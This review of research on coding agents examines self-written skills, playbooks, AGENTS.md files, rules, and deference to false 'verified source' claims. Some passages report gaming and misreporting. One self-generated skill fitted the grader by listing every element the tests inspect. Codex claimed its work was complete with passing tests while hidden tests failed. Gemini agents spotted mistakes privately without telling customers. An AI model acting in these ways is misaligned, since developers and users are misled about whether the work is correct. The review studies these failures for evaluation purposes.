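Skills that models wrote for themselves lowered success or barely changed it, which suggests that experts are still needed to write good ones. In SkillsBench, self-generated skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 points for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. Other tests found almost no effect. Bek and colleagues found a change of +0.005 on a 0-to-1 scale, and Tao and colleagues measured 42.9% with self-generated skills and 45.5% with none.

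Bad content only partly explains the losses in SkillsBench. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI logs that Li and colleagues audited, the agent never opened the skills in the second session. An unopened skill should not change the pass rate, so some of the deficit remains unexplained.

When agents did open these skills, they tended to trust them. In one task, agents had to find the mass of a 3D-scanned object. In the first session, the agent decided that the coordinates were in millimetres and built the conversion into a script. In both later runs, the agent used the script without checking this assumption and submitted a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. Li and colleagues later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading too, so the assumption was more defensible than the original scores suggest.

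Some agents keep a file of lessons, or playbook, which they extend after each task and load into later prompts. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied two such systems and found the results erratic. In one setting, the same model wrote three playbooks from the same training tasks in different orders. It scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with them, against 78.4 with no playbook. The worst playbook in the study lowered success by 69.6 points.

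To find the harmful lessons, Pham and colleagues grouped related ones into eight blocks. They then ran the agent on separate practice tasks, and in each run every block had an independent 50% chance of being in the prompt. The effect of block *j* is then the difference in average success between runs with it and runs without it:

$$\hat\theta_j = \bar{y}_{\text{with } j} - \bar{y}_{\text{without } j}$$

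Because each block is included at random, the other blocks are equally likely to be present on both sides of the comparison. One set of runs can therefore measure the effects of all eight blocks. Removing the blocks one at a time would take 4.5 times as many runs for the same precision. The researchers also adjust for how hard each task is.

In AppWorld, a test in which agents operate apps by writing code, the most harmful block contained rules about finishing a task. One rule required the agent to supply a "concrete, non-empty" answer in its final call, although many tasks need no answer. With such rules in the prompt, the model gave an unwanted answer on 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. The model that reviewed the runs had tagged this rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. Across 81 blocks, its tags had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with the measured effects.

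Pham and colleagues kept the blocks that raised success and then used further practice tasks to choose among the trimmed playbooks, the full ones and none. Average success was 66.9 with this method, 55.5 with the full playbook and 54.1 with no playbook. When the system selected lessons by its own judgement, the average was 53.8.

Agents can also damage expert-written procedures by rewriting them. Guo and colleagues asked six models to find problems in expert-written skills and improve them, thirty times in a row, without running a task or seeing a result. Each model then used its own rewritten skills. The average pass rate on SkillsBench fell from 40.2% to 25.7%, and about half of the drop came with the first rewrite.

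To find out what the rewrites removed, the researchers had each model write ten skills from the topic alone and checked which parts of the expert's text also appeared in them. Across three benchmarks, parts that appeared in all ten survived the thirty rewrites 84.2% of the time, while parts that appeared in none survived 23.1% of the time. The models were thus more likely to remove text they would not have written themselves, and that text was also more useful to them. Restoring it recovered 8.8 points on SkillsBench, while restoring the rest of the lost material recovered 4.4.

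### What feedback adds

Tao and colleagues got the opposite result. GPT-6 Luna passed 60.7% of runs with skills optimised by their system, Skill∞, and 56.4% with the human-curated ones. Skill∞ starts from a nearly empty skill for each of 83 SkillsBench tasks. An agent runs the task, works out from the logs why runs failed, and writes one or two revised skills. It tests each revision and submits it to a reviewer, a separate session without access to the agent's reasoning. The agent can try up to four revisions per skill.

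The system also revises the instructions it follows when improving skills. Without that step, it reached 55.9%, about level with the human-curated skills. Much of the full system's 4.3-point lead comes from five mathematics tasks, where its pass rate was 92.0%, compared with 40.0% for the human-curated skills. Without those tasks, the lead would be a little over one point. The human-curated skills did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance.

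Feedback could explain why these skills improved while the ones in the study by Guo and colleagues decayed. A model that rewrites a skill without seeing results has only the old text and its own habits to draw on, whereas a failed run can show that a habit is wrong. Jiang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they had a model distil skills from three successful and two failed runs, with or without labels identifying the failures. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 74.6% of the time with skills from the labelled runs and 40.0% with skills from the unlabelled ones. When all five runs were successful, removing the labels made little difference.

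More detailed feedback can prevent particular errors. The reviewing model wrote the rule about non-empty answers when it was told only whether a task had passed, but not when it was given the result of each test. However, the playbooks that scored 58.9 and 30.0 also came from runs with this detailed feedback, so information about failures does not guarantee good lessons. Tao and colleagues, like Pham and colleagues, also tested the new text on tasks before adopting it. This testing may matter more than detailed feedback, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

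This kind of testing needs tasks that a program can score, and a skill can score well by fitting the checker. The clearest success among the self-generated skills in SkillsBench was on a task to repair a web page whose layout shifted. The agent wrote that skill in a session that had run inside the environment used for grading. The skill named the faulty components and listed every page element that the tests would inspect, so it gave the answers for that one page.

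## Whether project instruction files and shared rules help

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md have had little measurable effect on how many tasks coding agents solve, but they clearly change how the agents work. Rules make the biggest difference when they state a choice that an agent could not infer from the code, and most benchmarks do not score such choices.

### Solved tasks with and without a file

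In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, mostly at ETH Zurich, tested four pairs of agent and model. Each agent worked with no instruction file, with one written by its own model, or with one from the project's developers. The researchers generated the model-written files with the set-up command that each agent's maker recommends.

The researchers used two sets of tasks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects, but none of those projects has an instruction file, so they could use it to test only model-written files. So they built CtxBench, with 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects with developer-written instruction files. Each task recreates a real change to the project. Many of the original changes came with poor descriptions and no tests, so GPT-5.2 wrote new ones, and the researchers checked them by hand. An agent solves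 a task if its code passes all the tests.

These are the success rates on CtxBench:

| Agent and model | No file | Model-written file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

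Developer-written files raised average success by 2.4 points. If the files had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 21% of the time (p = 0.21). This implies a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from a small loss to a gain of about 6 points. Model-written files lowered success by about 2 points on CtxBench (p = 0.37) and by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87).

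The study's current figures do not show that instruction files help or do harm, although some readers took an earlier version as proof of harm.

The paper also states that developer-written files beat model-written ones by 7%, which is a relative difference. The success rates were 62.0% and 57.8%, a gap of 4.2 percentage points. This is the only significant difference in success (p = 0.038), and nearly half of it arises because the model-written files did worse than no file at all.

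The effect on cost is much clearer. Model-written files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CtxBench, and developer-written files raised it by about 19%. The increase varied a lot between models. With developer-written files, it was about 6% for GPT-5.1 mini and 42% for GPT-5.2.

### Why the extra work did not help

The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times when it wasn't mentioned. With a file present, they also ran more tests, searched more and read more of the project. GPT-5.2 used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens, depending on the tasks and the type of file.

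This extra work rarely addressed what was stopping an agent from solving the task. Most model-written files included an overview of the project, which should help an agent find the right code. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by counting the steps before an agent first opened a file that the original developers had changed. The overviews did not meaningfully reduce that number. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps, because it searched for the instruction file and reread it when the text was already in its prompt.

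The overviews may have been redundant. When the researchers deleted the rest of each project's documentation, model-written files raised success by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. They left Claude Code out of this test to save money. A model writing an overview can mostly record only what it found in the project, and another agent can find the same things. Guo and colleagues similarly found that an expert's skill is valuable mostly for what the model would not have written itself.

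Removing the sections on testing from the model-written files cut GPT-5.2's cost per CtxBench task from $0.47 to $0.37. Success fell from 68.1% to 66.7%, a difference well within the noise.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, looked at why agents fail even when they have a context file. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 worked on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, all from three Python projects. The agents tried each task three times under each of three conditions: with no context file, with the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, and with a project wiki whose pages they could open when needed. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of attempts with no file and 55.6% with either AGENTS.md or the wiki. Codex succeeded in 58.8% with no file, 56.9% with AGENTS.md and 52.9% with the wiki.

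The similar success rates are weak evidence because the study is small. Khatri's simulation found that it would have missed a 30-point effect almost half the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. The individual failures are more informative. Khatri examined runs in which an agent had failed only a few tests and found that none had failed for lack of a fact that an instruction file could supply. In one task, for instance, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that waited for a request to fail and then tried again. A description of the project's folders and style would not have corrected that design.

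### Faster runs without more solved tasks

Another study, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that Codex finished faster and produced less output when it had a project's AGENTS.md file. Codex recreated 124 small changes from 10 projects, once with the file and once without. With the file, median run time fell by 28.6%, from 99 seconds to 70, and median output fell by 16.6%, from 2,925 tokens to 2,440.

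The study did not test whether the resulting code was correct. It compared the agent's output on 50 of the tasks with the developers' changes, but only to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt. A run can be short because the agent went straight to the right file or because it stopped too early, and these figures do not show which happened.

It is unclear why Gloaguen and colleagues found extra work while Lulla and colleagues found savings. Khatri suggests the results differ because the studies used different agents, one from the Codex family and one from the Claude family. This cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the four pairings that Gloaguen and colleagues tested used Codex, and both took more steps with a file.

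The tasks were different, though. Lulla and colleagues limited each change to 100 lines in at most five files, while the changes in CtxBench averaged 119 lines and ran to almost 2,000. Lulla and colleagues also kept only projects whose AGENTS.md covered conventions, architecture and the purpose of the project. An overview of the project may save a larger share of the work when the edit is small. One study measured effort in seconds and tokens, and the other in steps and dollars. No study has yet varied these factors one at a time.

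One of Khatri's projects shows that an instruction file can save an agent time without helping it solve more tasks. The project's AGENTS.md warns that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the warning and 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and its average running time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. The warning was useful for testing but did not help Claude design the change. This result comes from only five tasks, and Codex's running times did not improve.

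When cost and success both change, it helps to combine them:

$$\text{cost per solved task} = \frac{\text{average cost per attempt}}{\text{success rate}}$$

On CtxBench, developer-written files raised this figure for GPT-5.2 from about $0.58 to $0.79, because success improved much less than cost rose. For Qwen3-30B-Coder it stayed at about $0.28, because success and cost rose by about the same proportion. A team might still accept a higher cost if the file makes the code easier to maintain, which these figures don't measure.

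Rules can also change the code without changing how often it passes. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents*, gave a simple agent a set of hand-written rules from a public collection. On 100 programming problems, its pass rate was 45% with the rules and 47% without them, but the average program grew from 36 lines to 69. The researchers then had software rewrite the rules repeatedly and keep the versions that led to shorter code, with a penalty for any loss of correctness. With the rewritten rules, programs averaged 13 lines and the pass rate did not fall. The tests do not measure whether the missing lines were clutter or useful comments, so it is unclear whether developers would prefer the shorter programs.

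### Rules that state what the code cannot show

*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for written rules. It examines choices between two versions of code that both work. In its main example, an agent extends a small web service for managing tasks by adding an endpoint (an address where the service answers one kind of request) that returns a single task. The task's identifier can be the number 1 or the text "1", and the hidden tests accept either.

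When the researchers removed all existing endpoints, the four models they tested picked the same options across six decisions in 359 of 360 runs. For example, they returned identifiers as numbers. When every existing endpoint did the opposite, the agents followed the existing code, again in 359 of 360 runs. Adding a rule that only repeats a convention found throughout the surrounding code can therefore improve very little.

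But agents copied mainly from code close to the code they were writing. They adopted the less common option in 347 of 360 runs when the three existing endpoints for tasks used it, but in 13 of 360 when only the three endpoints for projects, a neighbouring part of the same service, used it. A team whose newer modules follow a new convention cannot count on agents to use it in the older ones.

The researchers then tried to move agents away from what all the existing code did. They used two of the six decisions and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol, with 60 runs per condition:

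| Guidance in the task description | Runs that passed the tests and made the requested choice |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example of the new choice | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

The example was unreliable because the agent could treat it as one more precedent, outnumbered by the existing endpoints. Sonnet ignored it in all 15 runs on identifiers. The written rule resolved the conflict by stating that it took precedence over the existing code. The experiment did not test a rule without that statement, and such a rule might have worked less well.

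Moving a rule from the task description to CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md made no difference, and all 60 runs succeeded in each case. In four open-source projects, agents wrapped their responses in a new format in 117 of 120 runs when the instruction file contained a rule requiring it, and in none of 120 runs without the rule.

The rule worked so well because it supplied information missing from the code. Old endpoints show what earlier developers did, but not why, or whether the team still wants it done that way.

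These results do not contradict the ETH Zurich study. Of the 240 runs that compared forms of guidance, 238 passed the functional tests, including runs that did not follow the team's intention. A benchmark that counts only passing tests would therefore have shown no effect from a rule that changed nearly every run. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend reserving instruction files for specific conventions and requirements that the project's other documentation does not contain.

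Rules about how to work can also be hard to infer from code. *ZORO* (2026) distinguishes coding rules, which govern the code itself, from process rules, such as updating the database after changing its structure or asking before a destructive action. An ordinary coding agent followed 59% of the coding rules but only 35% of the process rules. A system that added the rules to the agent's work and enforced them raised these figures to 75% and 87%, while the finished features remained about as complete. The researchers think that agents already pick up many coding rules from existing code. An agent can rarely tell from finished code whether its author asked permission first. Because the system also enforced the rules, the gains do not show that writing the process rules more clearly would have been enough.

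### Random rules and prohibitions

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported that random rules helped a coding agent as much as carefully chosen ones. They collected 679 rule files from GitHub and had Claude Code with Opus 4.6 fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real Python issues, using 58 tasks that the agent solved only some of the time. The agent solved 50.0% without rules, 63.8% with either carefully chosen or random rules, and 58.6% with rules for the wrong kind of project. This counts against the idea that rules help by supplying missing information, because a random collection should then not help much. The researchers suggest that almost any set of relevant-looking instructions makes the model work more carefully.

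The evidence that rules help is weak. None of the seven rule conditions differed significantly from the no-rule condition on its own. The argument for a gain is that all seven scored higher, which would be unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent. But all seven comparisons use the same no-rule result, with a single run per task. If the agent happened to do badly in the no-rule runs, every set of rules would look helpful.

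A second experiment suggests that this happened. It also used 58 tasks but averaged three runs of each, and the agent solved 60.3% without rules. The seven rule conditions in the first experiment averaged 59.6%, so their average advantage disappears against this steadier baseline, and the random and chosen rules are only 3.5 points ahead. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that the content of general rules hardly matters on these tasks than that having such rules helps.

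Zhang and colleagues also tested 18 common rules by removing one at a time from the full set. The three whose removal hurt most were prohibitions on refactoring unrelated code, installing new dependencies and modifying unrelated files. Instructions to do something, such as following the existing code style, had no clear effect or seemed to do harm. The researchers advise developers to specify what an agent must not do and to be wary of telling it what to do.

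This advice also goes beyond what the data support. The effects of the three rules amount to seven, three and two tasks out of 35. Only the first is statistically significant, and the researchers acknowledge that it would not be after a strict correction for testing 18 rules. In another test, they gave the agent one rule at a time on 17 tasks that it could usually solve. The ban on new dependencies, which had looked helpful in the 35-task test, was among the worst rules in this one, with four failures when about two would be expected from chance alone.

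The tasks also favour this kind of rule. Each SWE-bench Verified task is a specific bug fix with no later request for a larger redesign, so rewriting unrelated code can only hurt an agent's results.

Users of Claude Code do ask for things that an earlier instruction forbids, which may be why Anthropic's staff give different advice. Shihipar told Willison that the team now tries to supply more context and fewer instructions that say "do not do this", because Claude responds to them very strongly and they can confuse it when a user later asks for what they forbid. Shihipar was describing Opus 4.8 and newer models, not Opus 4.6, and gave no separate figures for prohibitions.

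Each piece of advice can be right in its own setting. A ban on editing unrelated files has almost no exceptions in an automated bug-fixing job, but in a system prompt that applies to every user it will sometimes contradict a legitimate request. Developers may be writing many prohibitions without considering this difference. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a survey of 99 practitioners in which 78% had changed their rules to correct an agent's mistakes, most often by adding another prohibition.

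### Losses that tests can miss

A reasonable-looking rules file can also make one agent perform much worse while hardly affecting others. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four coding agents worked with and without the same rules file. Codex CLI, running GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without the file and only 67.7% with it. For the other three agents together, the difference was 1.3 points. The study's checks found no real bugs of the kinds they covered in any condition, so the file had none of those bugs to prevent.

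Two of the rules conflicted. One required agents to add idempotency keys, labels that let a service recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. Another required them to do exactly what the task specified, and the task did not specify such keys. The conflict was accidental, so the experiment was not designed to measure how much of the drop it caused.

In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, although the code failed more than half of the hidden tests. A developer watching it might therefore not have noticed the problem. The reports were not necessarily false, because Codex may have meant its own tests.

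Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a milder version of this problem from April 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the change with the model on April 16.

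While investigating users' complaints that Claude Code had become worse, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the line in place, and the company withdrew it on April 20. The line does not account for all the complaints, which had begun in early March. Anthropic also blamed a lower default reasoning setting and a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation.

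The company does not explain why a limit on wording would hurt coding, but it says that Opus 4.7's long output makes it better at hard problems. The limit may therefore have cut text the model was using to work through a task. Because the instruction concerned style, a developer could easily have assumed that it would affect nothing else.

Ordinary testing can miss a loss of this size. If an agent succeeds about half the time, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points requires roughly 4,400 independent runs with the line and as many without it. The ETH Zurich study had 552 runs per condition on CtxBench, but it used the same tasks in each condition, which made it more sensitive than a study with that many independent runs. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also gives changes that might make the model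 less capable a longer trial period and releases them gradually.

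## What models do with supplied facts that are wrong

Language models often adopt a false statement from their prompt even when they would have answered correctly without it. They do so more often when the statement sounds authoritative. A user's wrong guess about the cause of a bug can stop a coding agent from fixing the bug. But a model that rejected every statement that contradicts its training would also reject correct ones, because new facts often contradict what it learned.

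### Two sources for one answer

A model stores what it learned in training in its weights. A fact in the prompt, such as one from an instruction file or a web page found by a search, can contradict that knowledge, and the model then has to favour one over the other.

Models' learned knowledge goes out of date, and they tend to make up answers about subjects that were rare in their training data. Developers therefore add relevant documents to the prompt, which training prepares models to use. In ordinary text, a name that has appeared once is likely to appear again, so a model that learns to predict text also learns to copy. Later training rewards models for answering questions from a given passage. These passages are usually right, so models get little practice at rejecting wrong ones.

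### Copying and recall

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tried to switch models between copying and recall by changing their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They used three small models with one or two billion parameters. The method has four steps:

1. Take a fact, such as that Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica, and choose a false answer, such as the Americas.
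2. Write two sentences containing the false answer. One asserts that Elkhorn Ridge is in the Americas. The other is irrelevant and mentions the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds.
3. Average the activations over thousands of sentences of each kind and subtract one average from the other. The result is a vector, $v = \mu_{\text{irrelevant}} - \mu_{\text{relevant}}$.
4. While the model answers new questions, add a multiple of this vector to its activations: $h' = h + \alpha v$. A positive $\alpha$ should make the model treat the false answer as irrelevant and recall what it learned. A negative one should make it copy.

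When the prompt contained a confident false sentence, the models almost never gave the true answer. A push of $\alpha = 30$ towards recall restored it in up to 66% and 74% of cases for the two larger models and 25% for the smallest. This worked only when the researchers applied the push at the false answer itself, and it made the output much less fluent. A push of only $\alpha = -3$ was enough to make the models copy from the prompt, and it worked at several points in the prompt with little effect on fluency.

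Inducing copying thus took a smaller push and did less damage, but it did not succeed more often. On the same set of questions, it worked in at most 34%, 46% and 15% of cases. The prompt also told the models to copy the answer from the passage if it was there, so some of their copying was due to that instruction. Larger models without that instruction may behave differently.

### Why an answer changed

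Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight model configurations 200 questions, each with a document that contained a wrong answer. Half the questions were about subjects with very popular Wikipedia pages and half about obscure ones. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are older than the strongest current models. They received the document in three ways:

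- after their own first answer, as a source that the user had found
- with an instruction to answer only from the document
- with an instruction to answer from their own knowledge, and a warning that the document might contain errors

The instruction strongly affected how often models switched. When told to use only the document, they gave its wrong answer 97.8% of the time on average. On the obscure subjects, the same model gave opposite answers under the first and third framings in 71 of the pairs compared (19.6%).

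Some of this switching is reasonable. Jeripity Venkata found earlier that models tend to keep their learned answer about famous subjects and adopt the document's answer about obscure ones, where they have learned less. Even on famous subjects, in 46% of the cases where a model followed the document against instructions, it had answered the question wrong beforehand.

The models' stated reasoning did little to explain why they switched answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read that Tsutomu Seki was a politician, it wrote in both framings that Seki was a Japanese astronomer who had helped discover a comet and also taught guitar. In one answer it partly accepted the claim, suggesting that the politician might be a different person of the same name, and in the other it rejected the claim. Across the 71 pairs, the reasoning behind opposite answers scored 0.784 for similarity in meaning, compared with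 0.817 for matching answers and 0.140 for unrelated questions.

These scores don't show that models concealed the document's influence, because Jeripity Venkata removed phrases that would acknowledge it, such as "the document says", before comparing the texts. A separate check tested whether models that adopted the wrong answer claimed to have known it already. It flagged between 3.6% and 15.2% of these wrong answers, depending on the model, but about 40% of the flags were false alarms. In one genuine case, Llama 4 Maverick invented a village in Nebraska called The Hague to support a false location.

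A model's rating of its own confidence was a somewhat better sign of whether it would follow the document. On obscure subjects, models that reported low confidence were more likely to follow it.

### False claims from a "verified source"

To tell deference from ignorance, Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, counted only trivia questions that a model had first answered correctly. They then asked each question again with the note "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was wrong. Seven of the eight models switched to the wrong answer on between 45% and 88% of these questions.

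On a matched set of 1,024 questions, they also compared the note with a user who claimed to be a domain expert and was "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. The last two columns give the change in the share of wrong answers, in percentage points:

| Model | Correct answers flipped by the note | Effect of "verified source" | Effect of expert user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | +79.6 | +0.8 |
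| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The other three models flipped on 44.9% to 82.9% of questions and showed a smaller gap between source and user. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is less complete than the others because the scoring program could not read almost a quarter of its answers.

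The wording of the note also mattered. All five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) flipped least often when the note was a hedged suggestion and most often when it cited a verified source. Every version contained the same wrong answer, so the presence of a note alone cannot explain the difference. Comparing notes with users is harder because the user's "pretty sure" is weaker than the note's "verified". Kumar and Chopra therefore tested three open-weight models with prompts that quoted the same claim and attributed it to either a verified expert source or the user. The models still followed the claim more often when it was attributed to the source, by 20 to 50 points.

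The two kinds of deference also seem to be partly separate inside these three models. Kumar and Chopra found one direction in the activations associated with endorsement by a source and another associated with endorsement by a user. Removing the source direction reduced agreement with a false source by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user direction reduced it by at most 11. Training a model not to defer to its users may therefore do little to reduce its deference to false documents.

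The instruction hierarchy does not solve this problem either, because it ranks commands. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) studies what happens when commands conflict. A model can correctly ignore a command planted in a web page and still believe a false statement on the same page. The word "verified" is not evidence that anyone checked the statement, because whoever writes the page can add it.

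### Wrong diagnoses from users

Agents might do better than a model answering trivia, because they can read the code and run tests. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with bug reports in which the user's explanation was plausible but wrong. One report concerned `f1_score`, which measures how well a program assigns labels. The function averaged the scores of all the labels instead of only those the user selected. The user thought this happened because the selection included label 0, but the researchers traced the error to code that ignored the selection.

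The researchers froze an agent's work just before a decision of this kind and had different models choose the next step. A judge model then assessed whether each step was faithful to the evidence. Among models with complete results, the failure rate in the category that includes misleading diagnoses ranged from 20.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 49.3% for a small Qwen model. These rates are approximate because the judge agreed with human raters only about three-quarters of the time. All the models date from 2024 and 2025.

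Newer agents still have the problem. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, added misleading suggestions to tasks from six existing benchmarks. For the coding tasks, a model with access to the correct solution wrote a wrong suggestion, beginning with "I think". The suggestion never replaced the goal, and a solution that would have passed before still passed. These are the success rates without and with it:

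| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2% → 68.8% | 67.4% → 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0% → 70.8% | 68.5% → 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8% → 71.4% | 67.4% → 53.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% → 75.5% | 67.9% → 61.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% → 64.0% | 76.5% → 58.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never followed the false trivia note, yet it lost almost half of its successes on Terminal-Bench when given misleading suggestions, so resistance to a false answer in one setting evidently does not carry over to the other. The table is less suitable for ranking the models, because each Gemini model wrote its own misleading suggestions on Terminal-Bench, while Claude and GPT-5.5 received theirs from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Terminal-Bench also has only 89 tasks, so Claude's six-point loss could be noise.

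Wu and colleagues report larger losses when they count only tasks an agent had solved without the suggestion. On Terminal-Bench, Claude failed 25.5% of those tasks, although its overall score fell by only 9.1% in relative terms. The 25.5% figure overstates the harm because an agent can fail a task by chance on the second attempt, and the count excludes tasks it solved only with the suggestion.

A judge model also examined the cases where agents complied with a bad suggestion. Most often, the agent had accepted the suggestion as fact without examining it (53.5% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.3% for GPT-5.5). Agents seldom gave the user's authority as their reason. Part of the problem may therefore be a general failure to check assumptions, wherever they come from. *Failure as a Process* (2026) supports this reading. It analysed 1,184 failed runs by coding agents and found that the most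 common trigger of the decisive error was an unverified assumption made by the agent itself (30.7%).

Sometimes an agent spots the mistake but doesn't mention it. In simulated customer service, the Gemini models recognised the mistake while reasoning privately in about 92% of conversations, but in 23% to 34% of those conversations they never told the customer.

A general warning about misleading suggestions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on Terminal-Bench from 36.0% to 55.1% but left its score on SWE-bench Verified unchanged. Telling the agent exactly which suggestion to ignore restored almost all of the lost performance on both benchmarks, but a developer who knew which suggestion was misleading could delete it.

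### What resistance would cost

If models relied only on their training, nobody could correct or update them through the prompt. Kumar and Chopra likewise point out that a reliable source can correct an error or supply something missing from training.

The difficulty is that a correct update and a false one can look the same. Suppose a coding model learned in training that OpenAI's models accept both `none` and `low` as reasoning settings. Its project notes might contain either of these lines:

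- "GPT-6 Astra does not accept `none`. Use `low`."
- "GPT-6 Astra does not accept `low`. Use `medium`."

The first is correct and the second is false. Both contradict what the model learned, are stated with equal confidence, and would appear in the same file, so the text gives the model no reason to accept one and reject the other.

Let *q* be the share of such contradicting notes that are correct. Let *t* be how often the model follows a correct note and *s* how often it follows a false one. If the learned answer is right whenever the note is wrong, the model's accuracy is

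$$qt + (1-q)(1-s)$$

When the model cannot tell correct notes from false ones, *t* and *s* are equal. If 19 of every 20 notes are correct, a model that always follows them is right 95% of the time, and one that never follows them is right 5% of the time. But the second model would get a perfect score on a test that contains only false notes.

The flip rates Kumar and Chopra report measure only *s*. Removing an authority direction from Qwen3.5's activations cut its agreement with false sources on trivia from 42.7% to 5.2%, but the experiment did not measure whether the model still used correct sources. Kumar and Chopra recommend that future tests measure both.

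An agent that can check a supplied fact can do better than one that always trusts or always distrusts what it is given. One request to GPT-6 Astra with the setting at `low` would show that the note is false. In XYEval, Wu and colleagues instructed two Gemini models always to follow the misleading suggestions, but the agents still solved 50.2% and 60.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks because running tests let them correct themselves. But an agent can't run a test to find out whether a team agreed last month to stop supporting an old file format, so it has to trust the note or ask someone.

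## How added information changes a model's confidence

Text added to a prompt can raise a model's confidence without raising its accuracy. In experiments with small open models, irrelevant passages made models more confident, and contradictory passages worsened calibration while confidence stayed about the same. Agents given a correct and complete procedure, however, predicted their own scores more accurately. No study found so far has measured how a skill or an instruction file affects an agent's stated confidence.

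### Measuring calibration

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it says it is 80% confident. The usual measure of how far a model falls short of this is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the model's $N$ answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. For each bin they take the distance between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average these distances, with more weight for bins that hold more answers:

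$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence.

The Brier score compares each stated probability $f_i$ with the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

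Lower is better on both measures. A model that always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25.

Suppose a model answers ten questions about a project under three conditions and gives all ten answers the same confidence each time:

| Added text | Confidence | Right answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 6 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| A good note | 95% | 8 of 10 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| A misleading note | 95% | 5 of 10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

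All ten answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is the gap between confidence and accuracy. Without a note, the squared error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each right answer and 0.9² = 0.81 for each wrong one. The Brier score is the average over all ten answers, 0.33.

Both notes raise confidence by 5 points. With the good note this does no harm, because accuracy rises by 20 points. With the misleading note accuracy falls by 10 points, so the model is now surer and more often wrong. For average confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, the change in overconfidence is

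$$\Delta(c-a) = \Delta c - \Delta a$$

A study that reports only the change in confidence therefore can't show whether the added text made calibration better or worse.

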